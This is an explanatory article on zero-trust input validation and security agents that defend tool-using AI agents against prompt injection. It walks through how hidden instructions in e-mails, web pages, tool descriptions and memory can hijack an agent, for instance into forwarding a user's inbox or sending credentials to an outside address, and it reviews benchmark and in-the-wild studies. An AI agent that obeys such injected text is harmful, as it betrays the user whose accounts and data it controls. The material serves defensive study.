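# Zero-trust input validation and dedicated security agents for tool-using AI systems

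## How content that an agent reads can change what it does

Zero-trust input validation and dedicated security agents are two proposed defences for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Such a system, called an agent, is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it search a mailbox, open a web page or make a payment. The user makes a request, and the model chooses the tool calls to carry it out. As it works, the agent takes in a good deal of untrusted content, meaning any text, image or data from a party who has no authority to instruct it. An attacker can write such content so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. Zero-trust input validation treats every input as untrusted, whatever its source, until it has passed a check. A security agent is a separate model that judges what the agent reads or proposes to do.

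### The agent loop

For example, a user might type a single request to an office assistant: "Pay today's supplier invoice." The assistant can read mail, look up suppliers in the company's records, make payments and send mail. It then works in a loop.

1. An ordinary program surrounding the model assembles one long text, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. This is the context window, the text that the model reads.
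2. The model continues the text. When the continuation takes the form of a tool call (the name of a tool plus the values to run it with, such as a search term or an amount), the program runs that tool.
3. The program adds the tool's result to the context window.
4. The model reads the whole text again, now longer, and produces either the next tool call or a closing answer to the user.

In a run without an attack, the agent first searches the mailbox and finds the supplier's e-mail, which gives an amount and a bank account number. It may then look up the supplier before it pays. Each tool call depends on everything in the context window at that moment, and after the mail search that includes words the supplier wrote. The agent needs those words to pay the bill, because the user never mentioned an amount. It has to use the facts in the e-mail without following instructions in it, which is difficult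 because both come in the same form.

### Why instructions and data arrive as the same text

Older software had a similar problem, and programmers found a fix. A website that looks up customers by name may build its database query by inserting whatever the visitor typed into a command in SQL, the standard language for databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is known as SQL injection. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database engine treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains.

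Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3, an OpenAI model, abandon the translation and print something else. Willison, a programmer, compared the attack to SQL injection and wished for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps instructions separate from data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for instructions and input, and that attacks through the input field still worked. Four days after that post, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post saying that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,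 on the current architecture of language models.

The reason lies in step 2 of the loop. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argued that the comparison with SQL misleads developers. It was written by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre who signs with only an initial. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce the difference. A language model processes all its text the same way, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can put tags around untrusted text, and companies can train a model to give real instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one. David C grants that some of this makes attacks harder. But these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have, and he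 concludes that there may never be a complete cure like the one for SQL. His argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. It also applies only to the model itself, since ordinary code around the model can still separate things that the model cannot.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker personally types the text into the system. Goodside did this. That same week, a recruitment start-up released a bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and many Twitter users did the same to it.

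*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which content the agent reads contains text meant to change what the agent does. The attacker needs no access to the system. An innocent user can trigger the attack by asking a question that leads the agent to a page containing such text. Greshake and colleagues carried out the attack against Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, against code-completion engines and against test applications they had built. Their demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

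They also described several ways in. Others appear in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance of May 2026 that the agency wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Between them they cover at least six routes:

- Web pages. An attacker publishes a page and waits for a search or a link to bring an agent to it. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to a human visitor still affected Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it.
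- E-mail. Here the attacker need not wait. Anyone who knows an address can put text in front of the assistant that reads its mail.
- Files, including code that a programmer imports and, for models that accept them, images. David C's example is a job candidate who hides a line of text in a CV bound for an automated screening system.
- Tool descriptions. These enter the context window at step 1, before the agent has read a single e-mail, and an outside supplier may have written them. The agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that a connected tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model.
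- Stored memory. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may copy an injection into them and read it again in a later session.
- Messages from other agents. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can reach the first.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. The agencies use invented scenarios to illustrate the dangers of tools and of trust between agents, but researchers have begun to count actual cases involving web pages.

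### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

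Hardy found no line of code to blame, because the code had been correct until the engineers added the permission. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. A program is a confused deputy when a party without its authority manages to misuse that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. With capabilities, customers can pass on only the permissions they hold, and nobody outside the company holds one for the billing file.

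An agent closely fits the confused deputy pattern. It can use the user's mailbox and bank account, and strangers write some of the text that influences what it does. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that designers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. He suggests assuming that, in the worst case, a successful attacker has in effect direct access to every tool the agent can use.

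### The invoice example in two versions

In case A, the e-mail with the supplier's invoice also hides an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent reads the e-mail, perhaps pays the invoice correctly, and makes one extra call to the send-mail tool. A defence can look for the instruction, which doesn't belong in an invoice e-mail, and for the extra call, which isn't needed to pay the invoice.

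In case B the e-mail contains a false bank account number but no instruction. The agent finds the e-mail, reads the amount and the account number, and pays, as the user asked. It calls the same tools in the same order as in an honest run, and only the account number in the e-mail is different. Reading the e-mail more closely will not expose the false number, because it looks like any other. Checking it against the company's own record of the supplier might, provided that the agent, or whatever supervises it, trusts the record over the e-mail.

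Case B is a confused deputy, arguably a purer example than case A, though it is not strictly a prompt injection and a human clerk could fall for the same fraud. Hardy's customer also gave the compiler no rogue instruction, just a file name where a file name belonged. The user loses money in both cases, so a defence described as treating every input as untrusted must also address case B.

### AgentDojo and the measures

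To measure how often such attacks work, researchers need a set of tasks and attackers' goals that they can run repeatedly against different models and defences. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an environment built for this, which is still in regular use. It simulates four settings: an office workspace (with mail, calendar and cloud drive), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have 74 tools and 97 user tasks. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill that it must first read from a file, much like the invoice example. The environment also includes 27 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

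The collection has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers across all four settings.

In each case the environment places the attack text where an outsider could realistically write it and the agent will read it during the user's task, such as in the body of an e-mail. After the run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated world to see whether money moved or a message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection that took over the agent might take over the judge too. They wrote every attacker's goal as an instruction to the agent, so AgentDojo tests case A attacks, and a good score on it is no evidence about case B.

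The most quoted result of such tests is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is reached. The rate depends on what is counted. AgentDojo counts pairs of a user task and an injection task, and researchers who try several attack texts on one pair may count the pair as a successful attack if any of the texts works. The test conditions matter at least as much. Against GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, one attack text succeeded in 45.8% of cases, but in 23.2% when it addressed the user by the wrong name. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal, which required two unrelated malicious steps, was never fully met. The models are long out of date, but these differences are a good reason to distrust any success rate reported without its conditions.

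Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with a defence in place. The attack success rate can be misleading without it, because an agent that refuses every task would have a success rate of zero for attacks. AgentDojo measures utility with and without an attack, and in 2024 most models scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

The false positive rate of a guard model, a separate model that screens content or actions, is the share of harmless items it flags as attacks. All these figures also depend on the attacker. A static attack is a text fixed in advance without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular static attack but fails against an adaptive one.

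### Injections found in the wild

None of this shows whether anyone attacks agents outside the laboratory. Google examined that question in a study of public web pages published in April 2026. Its researchers searched for wording typical of prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Google's Gemini model then sorted the candidates by intent, and people reviewed what remained.

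Much of what Google found was mischief or self-interest, such as pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests from site owners about how to summarise their pages, attempts to get a business recommended, and notices to keep AI agents away, one of which lures them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others to delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged these crude, mostly the experiments or pranks of individual site owners, and saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so it is hard to tell whether this is a trend or a handful of extra pages.

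In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl. They confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed about 80% of these injections. Results from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400, and 54 templates account for 95% of that total. About 70% are in parts of a page that a browser never displays.

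Their search also shows that a filter with a low false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms when real injections are rare. The keyword filter matched 20,350 Common Crawl pages, and more than half were harmless, many of them tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Yet the filter's false positive rate across all the pages searched was below one in 100,000.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections work in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models had to summarise web pages containing them. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. These rates measure how often the models obeyed the injections, not how often harm resulted, because a model writing a summary has no payment tool.

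Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, is more pessimistic. *Fooling AI Agents*, which it published in March 2026, describes injections on live websites that try to trigger unauthorised payments, and a scam advertisement with hidden text aimed at AI systems that vet advertisements. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now actively using the technique. It offers good evidence of attempts but little evidence that they succeed, and it acknowledges that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a deployed advertisement checker. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against these attacks.

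All three studies looked at the web and left out e-mail, the route in the invoice example. With e-mail, the attacker picks the victim and no public archive keeps a copy. The two Common Crawl searches also started from known wordings, so they could miss an instruction phrased differently and would not have found a false account number, as in case B.

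## What zero trust means when applied to an agent's inputs

When the office assistant looks for an invoice, it fetches the supplier's e-mail from the company's own mail server. A stranger may have written that e-mail, but a developer could easily treat it as internal data. Zero trust began as a rejection of a similar habit in network security, where companies trusted requests because they came from inside their own network. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

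### The NIST model

Companies used to concentrate their defences at the edge of the network, with a firewall between their own machines and the internet. Employees who logged in could reach a broad range of systems, and so could an attacker who got past the firewall. Remote work, personal devices and cloud services made it hard to say where the edge was. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the case against relying on defences there. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term zero trust.

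Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request for access, on the assumption that attackers are already inside the network. Each decision should follow least privilege, which means granting only the permissions that the task requires. They list seven tenets and describe them as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach:

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources.
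2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network. It keeps messages confidential, protects them from alteration and authenticates the sender.
3. It grants access to individual resources one session at a time. Permission to use one resource brings no automatic permission to use another.
4. A policy determines access from current facts, such as the user's identity, the state of the device and any departure from usual behaviour.
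5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It authenticates and authorises strictly before it allows access, and it keeps reassessing trust afterwards.
7. It gathers as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses this to improve its security.

To apply these tenets, a policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. When an employee asks for a payroll file, the enforcement point in front of the file forwards the request to the decision point. There, a policy engine makes and logs a decision based on the company's rules and information about the employee, the laptop and current threats. The decision point's other component, the policy administrator, then sends the enforcement point a command to open or refuse the connection, and issues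 any credential the session needs. The enforcement point monitors an open connection until it ends. These components communicate on a control plane, which is separate from the data plane that carries the file, whereas an agent's context window does not separate control from data.

Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain where the enforcement point should be. Passengers pass through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is treated as trusted. The boarding area is an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have already gone through, so the zone should be as small as possible and the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever it protects.

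### From access requests to inputs

Practitioners often condense zero trust into three principles: verify explicitly, enforce least privilege and assume breach. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, uses this version in discussing agents. The NIST tenets concern access to resources, so each principle needs some interpretation before it yields a rule about the text an agent reads. One reasonable reading is this:

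| Principle | Rule for inputs | What performs the check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify explicitly | Check each item's source, integrity and content, even if it comes from an internal system | Ordinary code for source, integrity and format; a guard model or a person for content | Before the item enters the context window |
| Least privilege | Let the agent read only what the task needs, and let content supply facts without giving it authority to direct the agent | A policy check, which is ordinary program code that allows or refuses a tool call by fixed rules | Before each tool call, including calls that fetch data |
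| Assume breach | Expect some hostile text to pass every check, and treat an agent that has read untrusted content as possibly hijacked | Policy checks, monitoring and human approval | From the first untrusted item to the end of the run |

The program surrounding the model is a natural place to enforce zero trust because every tool call and result passes through it. It can hold either one until fixed code or a guard model decides whether to let it through. The agent's own model is a poor choice for this decision because the text being checked could influence the model. A guard model also reads the text, so it is somewhat vulnerable too, but it doesn't need access to tools.

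In the invoice example, the program would first limit the mail search to messages from known suppliers, which leaves an attacker fewer places to write. Before the e-mail entered the context window, the program would check that it came from the supplier's mail system, that the attachment had a permitted format and that the text contained no apparent instruction to the agent. The agent could then use the amount and the account number. If it proposed a payment or a message to an outside address, a policy check would examine that call as though the e-mail were hostile, even though it had passed the earlier checks.

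An approval can outlast the conditions that justified it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions. When an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the agent can still call account-management functions that should have required a fresh decision each time. The agencies therefore recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for every request. The same reasoning applies to inputs. A web page can change after it passes inspection, so approving a site once doesn't cover everything the agent will read there.

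### Where the translation fails

An access-control system examines requests, but the supplier in the invoice example never makes one. The agent requests messages from the mail server, the decision point confirms that the agent is authentic and may read the mailbox, and the enforcement point opens the connection. Every component works correctly, and the attacker's text still arrives as part of an authorised reply. These controls prevent unauthorised access to the mailbox, but defending against indirect prompt injection requires protecting the agent from the messages it reads.

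Rose and colleagues also limit their tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners. The tenets don't cover dealings with the anonymous public, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. Much of what an agent reads comes from such outsiders. Some zero trust policies can extend to people with a special relationship to the organisation, such as registered customers. A company could therefore require its regular suppliers to log in to a portal and submit invoices there, but it couldn't impose a similar requirement on every website its agent visits.

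A login only shows which account sent an invoice, so an attacker who has taken over a supplier's account can still log in successfully. Similarly, a reputable website can prove its identity and encrypt the connection while serving a comment that a stranger posted.

An agent can also pass every identity check after an attacker has hijacked it. In *The Agent Identity Problem*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, Valenzuela describes an agent that summarises a supplier's contract. Hidden text in the contract makes the agent send credentials to an outside address, while the user receives a normal summary and the security team sees no alert. The agent has a valid identity, a trusted device and an ordinary network address throughout. Valenzuela argues that checks on identity, device and network cannot show what the agent is trying to do or whether someone has subverted it.

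Checking the agent's software has the same limitation. The agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. A prompt injection changes the text in the context window but not the code, so an agent hijacked this way would still pass.

Resilient Cyber attributes the difficulty to traditional zero trust's assumption that a user or program will behave within known bounds once it has access. An agent may have legitimate permission to read customer records and to send e-mail, and a prompt injection can lead it to e-mail those records out. The fourth NIST tenet offers a partial remedy by allowing a policy to take unusual behaviour into account. That could catch case A if the assistant has never forwarded a whole inbox. In case B the assistant pays one invoice, as it does every day, so monitoring won't detect anything unusual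 unless it also compares account numbers.

### Trust in a source, in a message's integrity and in its meaning

The term "zero trust" is confusing partly because "trust" covers three different judgements. Trust in a source is confidence about who sent a message. Trust in integrity is confidence that nobody altered the message on the way. Trust in meaning is confidence that the message is true and that its sender has the authority to make any request it contains.

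Cryptography can support the first two. With a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to compute a value from the message, and the recipient uses the matching public key to confirm that the secret key's holder signed exactly that text. The agencies recommend signatures for authorised commands. For calls between agents, they recommend mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides prove their identity. They also recommend checking messages for freshness. Otherwise, an attacker could resend last month's genuine invoice with its valid signature, and the company might pay it twice.

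Checks on source, integrity and freshness don't establish that an account number is correct. If the attacker in case B writes from the supplier's own compromised mailbox, the e-mail can pass all three. The company still needs to check the account number against its own supplier record, or call the supplier on a phone number it already has. The agencies give similar advice when they recommend confirming critical details of an agent's output against multiple sources, but here the false account number in the output came from the agent's input.

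In Case A, the supplier may be genuine and the e-mail unaltered, but a supplier has no authority to tell the assistant to forward its user's mail. Authority can be missing inside a company too. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, although the insider is outside the IT group that holds such privileges. A related recommendation from OpenAI, in a paper for enterprise security teams, is to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

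A provenance label, which is a record kept outside the model of where a piece of data came from, can help with authority. If the program has labelled a passage as supplier e-mail, a policy check can block that passage from determining who receives a message. Making the model respect the label is harder. The agencies advise agents to consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions, and developers to arrange the context in a clear hierarchy of instructions. Both measures depend on the model's judgement, so David C's objection applies to them.

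A label also doesn't establish whether the content is true. A trusted database may contain an account number that someone copied from a fraudulent email last year, and an unknown website may have the right answer.

### Why trust does not carry over

Content usually changes form between entering the company and reaching the agent. Suppose the invoice is a scanned image attached to an e-mail. One program extracts the words from the image, a first agent summarises them and a second agent makes the payment. A check on the text of the original e-mail would have missed the words in the image, because they had not yet been extracted. The summary is also new text, and the payment agent receives it from an authenticated agent inside the company.

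Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, uses the term trust inheritance for cases in which one component accepts another's output without checking it independently. Schwarz proposes that decoded or transformed content remain untrusted until something explicitly reclassifies it. Each segment of the context should also carry tags for its provenance and capabilities, and content should be verified before it shapes a plan, triggers a tool or enters stored memory.

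Under this rule, the program inspects the invoice e-mail on arrival, then inspects the extracted text as if it were a new e-mail. The first agent's summary keeps the label "supplier" because its facts came from the supplier, even though the company's agent wrote it. A gate examines the summary before the payment agent reads it, and another examines the payment before it goes out. If either agent saves the account number for next month, another gate checks the number before it enters memory. Stored content also needs a check when it is retrieved because, as Schwarz notes, saved material can otherwise re-enter processing without re-evaluation.

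Schwarz sorts 41 recurring patterns of failure by the mechanism behind them. The main measurements come from text-only sessions in August and September 2025 with commercial models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, plus a small Microsoft model that ran locally. Schwarz observed models inferring a request from indirect cues and then answering it as though it had been made openly. Instructions could also persist in a conversation and take effect again several turns later. In several settings, the configurations better at recovering disguised intent were also more likely to produce output that put it into practice, though Schwarz also reports counterexamples. If that result holds more widely, the zero-trust rule becomes more important as models improve, because a capable model can extract a request from content in which a simpler filter finds nothing.

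These experiments support Schwarz's diagnosis of the problem better than they support the proposed defence. Schwarz connected no tools and executed none of the output, so the results cover only the text that models wrote, rather than actions taken by agents. The defence, a design called Countermind that Schwarz describes in a companion work, has not yet been tested empirically.

Repeated checks also have limits. If the same guard model examines the e-mail, the extracted text and the summary, an attack that exploits a weakness in that model may pass all three times. Each check also adds time, cost and another chance of blocking a harmless invoice. In case B, the provenance label helps more than repetition because the payment agent's policy check can use it to identify that the account number came from an e-mail and not from the company's records.

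### What governments and companies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance give the broadest official advice on inputs. They recommend robust validation and sanitisation of all agent inputs, where sanitisation means removing or neutralising dangerous parts of an input before anything uses it. They also recommend filtering for prompt injection, analysing the meaning of inputs to detect malicious instructions, and validating what tools send back. A secondary agent, acting as a security agent, should validate new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out.

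The agencies claim only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and they advise several overlapping layers so that security doesn't depend on any single mechanism. They also advise giving the model relevant retrieved documents to reduce factual errors. This adds to a problem they warn about in the same passage, that data from tools and memory expands the opportunities for attack. Retrieved documents therefore need the same checks as other inputs.

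In May, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a guide for companies in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). The announcement describes three tiers of controls and an eight-phase workflow that includes controls on inputs and outputs. *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by Pomerium, which sells access-control software, covers the controls more fully. According to Pomerium, Anthropic accepts that traditional input sanitisation does not fully carry over to agents. An agent's inputs are free-form, so checks on length and format have limited effect. The lowest tier uses these checks and pattern filters, the middle tier adds filtering by known attack patterns and by meaning, and the highest adds classifiers and human approval.

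The agencies, by contrast, recommend injection filters and analysis of meaning without reserving them for more demanding organisations. Pomerium describes the lowest tier as sufficient on its own only for small teams, and the highest as an aspiration for most organisations. But a small company's assistant reads the same open web as a bank's, so the tiers make more sense as a measure of how much damage a hijacked agent could do than of how likely an attack is to reach it.

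Anthropic's guide also proposes a test for any security control, which the review *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* quotes approvingly: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" Automated attackers can keep trying at low cost, so a control that only slows them down may eventually fail. The reviewer replies that attackers also pay for their models' output and have limited budgets. Most filters that look for hostile wording only make an attack tedious, because an attacker can try another wording. Removing the send-mail tool from the assistant would make the forwarding in case A impossible, but the assistant could then no longer reply to suppliers.

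Resilient Cyber reports that the guide has a similar ranking. Hard boundaries, which are controls in code that the agent cannot override, should come first. Soft boundaries depend on the agent following an instruction, such as one to ask before deleting files, and should never be the only protection against a catastrophic action. The newsletter also quotes Anthropic as calling language models "inherently somewhat insecure". *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's later guide for security executives, says that attack success rates keep falling but are not zero.

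Valenzuela's shorter scheme for SANS has three layers. The first inspects content before the agent reads it, though Valenzuela says planners must assume attackers will get past it. The second compares each action with the scope the organisation wrote down when it introduced the agent. The third uses honey tokens, decoy credentials or records that no legitimate task requires, so any access to one raises an alarm.

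In case A, the assistant is allowed to send mail, so the second layer stops the attack only if the scope also limits who may receive it. A decoy message in the inbox could raise an alarm when the agent tries to forward everything, but possibly too late to prevent the loss. In case B, the first layer finds no instruction, the payment falls within the agent's scope, and the agent never encounters a decoy.

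These recommendations rest on little evidence that the input checks work. The agencies cite no study for their advice on inputs, though they refer readers to established security frameworks and the NIST model. Valenzuela cites figures on the scale of the problem, including 297 confirmed supply-chain attacks in 2025 and a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Valenzuela also demonstrates an injection live but gives no test results for the three layers.

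It is harder to tell what evidence Anthropic's guide rests on. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a review of the guide, calls its security content competent but objects that it has no named authors or references, and lists input sanitisation among the established practices it repeats without citation. The news site ForkLog reports that the guide refers to the NIST model and to zero trust guidelines from the US National Security Agency. *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, from the aggregator BestHub, says the guide also refers to Microsoft research on why models cannot reliably separate information from commands. These accounts could all be true if the guide names outside work in its text without formal citations. The Microsoft research is evidence that the problem exists, and the NIST and NSA guidelines are further advice, but none of them shows how many attacks an input filter stops.

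The agencies acknowledge that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and may reflect only part of real conditions. They say these gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. For now they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude giving an assistant access to the company's bank account.

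## Checking inputs with fixed rules

Ordinary code can perform checks that don't depend on what an input means, such as looking up a sender in a list, counting characters or testing whether a field contains a date. It applies the same rule every time, whatever an e-mail says. However, it can only enforce properties that a programmer has defined exactly, and no programmer has managed to define "contains no instruction to the agent" that way.

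### Allowed sources and provenance labels

The system would first check the supplier's e-mail against an allowlist of sources the agent may read, admitting or refusing the message based on the sender's verified address. This guarantees that every admitted message came from a listed source, which shuts out most strangers who might attack the assistant. An allowlist suits an assistant that deals with a few hundred regular suppliers much better than one that researches the open web, where the user wants pages nobody has thought to list.

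The program then attaches a provenance label based on the message and the identity of the tool that fetched it. Later policy checks can rely on the label as long as every program that copies or transforms the data passes the label on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list allowlists and labels among the defences against attackers who control outside content such as web pages, PDFs and e-mails.

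Policy checks that use labels depend on the rules that assign them. If a mail search returns ten messages under the single label "mailbox", a policy check can't distinguish a colleague's note from a stranger's invoice. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes how CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs that control where an agent's data may flow, label each tool's reply chiefly by the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. But a tool that runs on the user's machine usually stays active for the whole session and receives the inputs to every call. A malicious tool could keep data from one call and release it in reply to another, which would make the second reply's label wrong.

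### Size, type and hidden text

A program can check the size and type of each raw message or file and pass on only those within set limits. A company might accept invoices only as PDFs of up to five pages. The program has to determine the type from the file's contents, because the sender chooses the file name. The limits guarantee that later programs receive only formats and amounts they can handle. They do little against prompt injection, since an instruction can fit in one sentence.

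Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, allows the same text to be encoded in many ways and includes lookalike and invisible characters. A normalising program converts variants in the decoded text to one standard form and deletes the invisible characters on its list. Sanitising markup is a similar step for web pages and formatted e-mail that removes elements a reader would never see. If only the cleaned text is passed on, these two steps guarantee that it contains none of the kinds of hidden text the programmer anticipated, and that later checks examine the same text that the model receives.

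Schwarz recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version and raising an alert if the raw text contains control characters. The program should also log what it removed and keep the provenance label on the normalised text. These checks need to run before the model's software splits the text into tokens, because a safety filter may split it differently than the model does. Some false alarms are likely, since emoji and several writing systems legitimately use invisible joining characters.

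In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured the two kinds of cleaning separately. They built 6,200 social-media-style pages and placed injections in invisible passages, off-screen passages, image descriptions, screen-reader labels and invisible characters. Open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters then answered questions using pages retrieved by a search component. The attack success rate was the share of questions for which the model followed an injected instruction. The models had no tools, so the study did not measure the harm that following these instructions could cause.

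Without cleaning, the average success rate across the five hiding places was 24.9%. Sanitising markup reduced it to 13.1%, and normalising characters reduced it to 21.3%. Each step worked mainly on its own kind of hiding place. Sanitising cut the rate for invisible passages from 34.0% to 12.3% but left invisible characters at 23.0%, while normalising reduced the rate for invisible characters to 7.8%. Neither made much difference to screen-reader labels, where the rate was only 9.6% to begin with. Combining all defences reduced the rate to 4.7%, but one of them required the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, which goes beyond cleaning the input.

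Cleaning inputs also reduces performance only slightly. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalising added five. With both steps, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points.

Of the attacks that survived the defences, 49% were instructions in visible body text, which cleaning is designed to keep. Guo and Wei also tested 2,350 real web pages. With sanitising, static attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time and a set of adaptive attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time. The adaptive test was fairly mild, because they left testing against attackers who fully know the system's prompts to future work.

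Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on real websites were in hidden parts of the page, so sanitising could stop many of those now on the web. Attackers can respond by using visible text instead, though a human visitor might notice it. That risk is small in an e-mail that only an assistant reads.

### Why the form of a field limits an attacker

A schema is a list of fields and their permitted values. Schema validation accepts a structured record only if every field is on the list and every value is permitted. This ensures that accepted records have the correct form, but not that their values are true.

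A field's form limits how much an attacker can send. A field with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A choice among four values carries at most 2 bits, so the attacker can only select one of four words that the developer wrote. A whole number from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits. A field of 200 free characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, carries up to 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,300 bits, which is enough for about 35 words of the attacker's own. A format check on this field does not stop an injection, because an instruction is also a valid string of characters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list weak schemas among the typical vulnerabilities in tool-using agents.

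Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built a defence on this limit. It isolates the model that reads untrusted text from the agent that chooses actions. The first may send the second only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. They worked out three designs:

- A shopping agent receives two numbers from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent uses the median scores and the number of reviews.
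- A calendar agent receives a list of meeting times, each chosen from predefined slots, in place of the other person's e-mails.
- A bug-fixing agent receives a bug category, a file number and line numbers in place of the bug report. The program converts the file number into a file name using a list it made before the run.

Jacob and colleagues report an attack success rate of zero in all three, with utility they call "strong, non-trivial". The rate is zero by design because the attack text cannot reach the agent that acts, and they ran the attacks only to confirm this.

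The guarantee depends on keeping the fields narrow. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists, because a long list of permitted values could encode a message. They also argue that whole numbers cannot represent an instruction, which is convincing for a score from 0 to 10. But a whole number with 396 digits has at least as many possible values as 200 free characters, so a schema should set a range for numbers too. The guarantee also covers only the text that the fields replace. In the shopping design, the agent still reads the rest of the product page, including the seller's description, as free text. Jacob and colleagues also exclude false information from the attacks they consider, so a reviewer can still lie about the product.

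### The invoice as three fields

For the invoice assistant, a schema might allow a supplier from the company's list of 500, an amount up to 999,999.99 and an eight-digit account number. Together, these three fields can carry about 62 bits, roughly as much as nine characters of free text.

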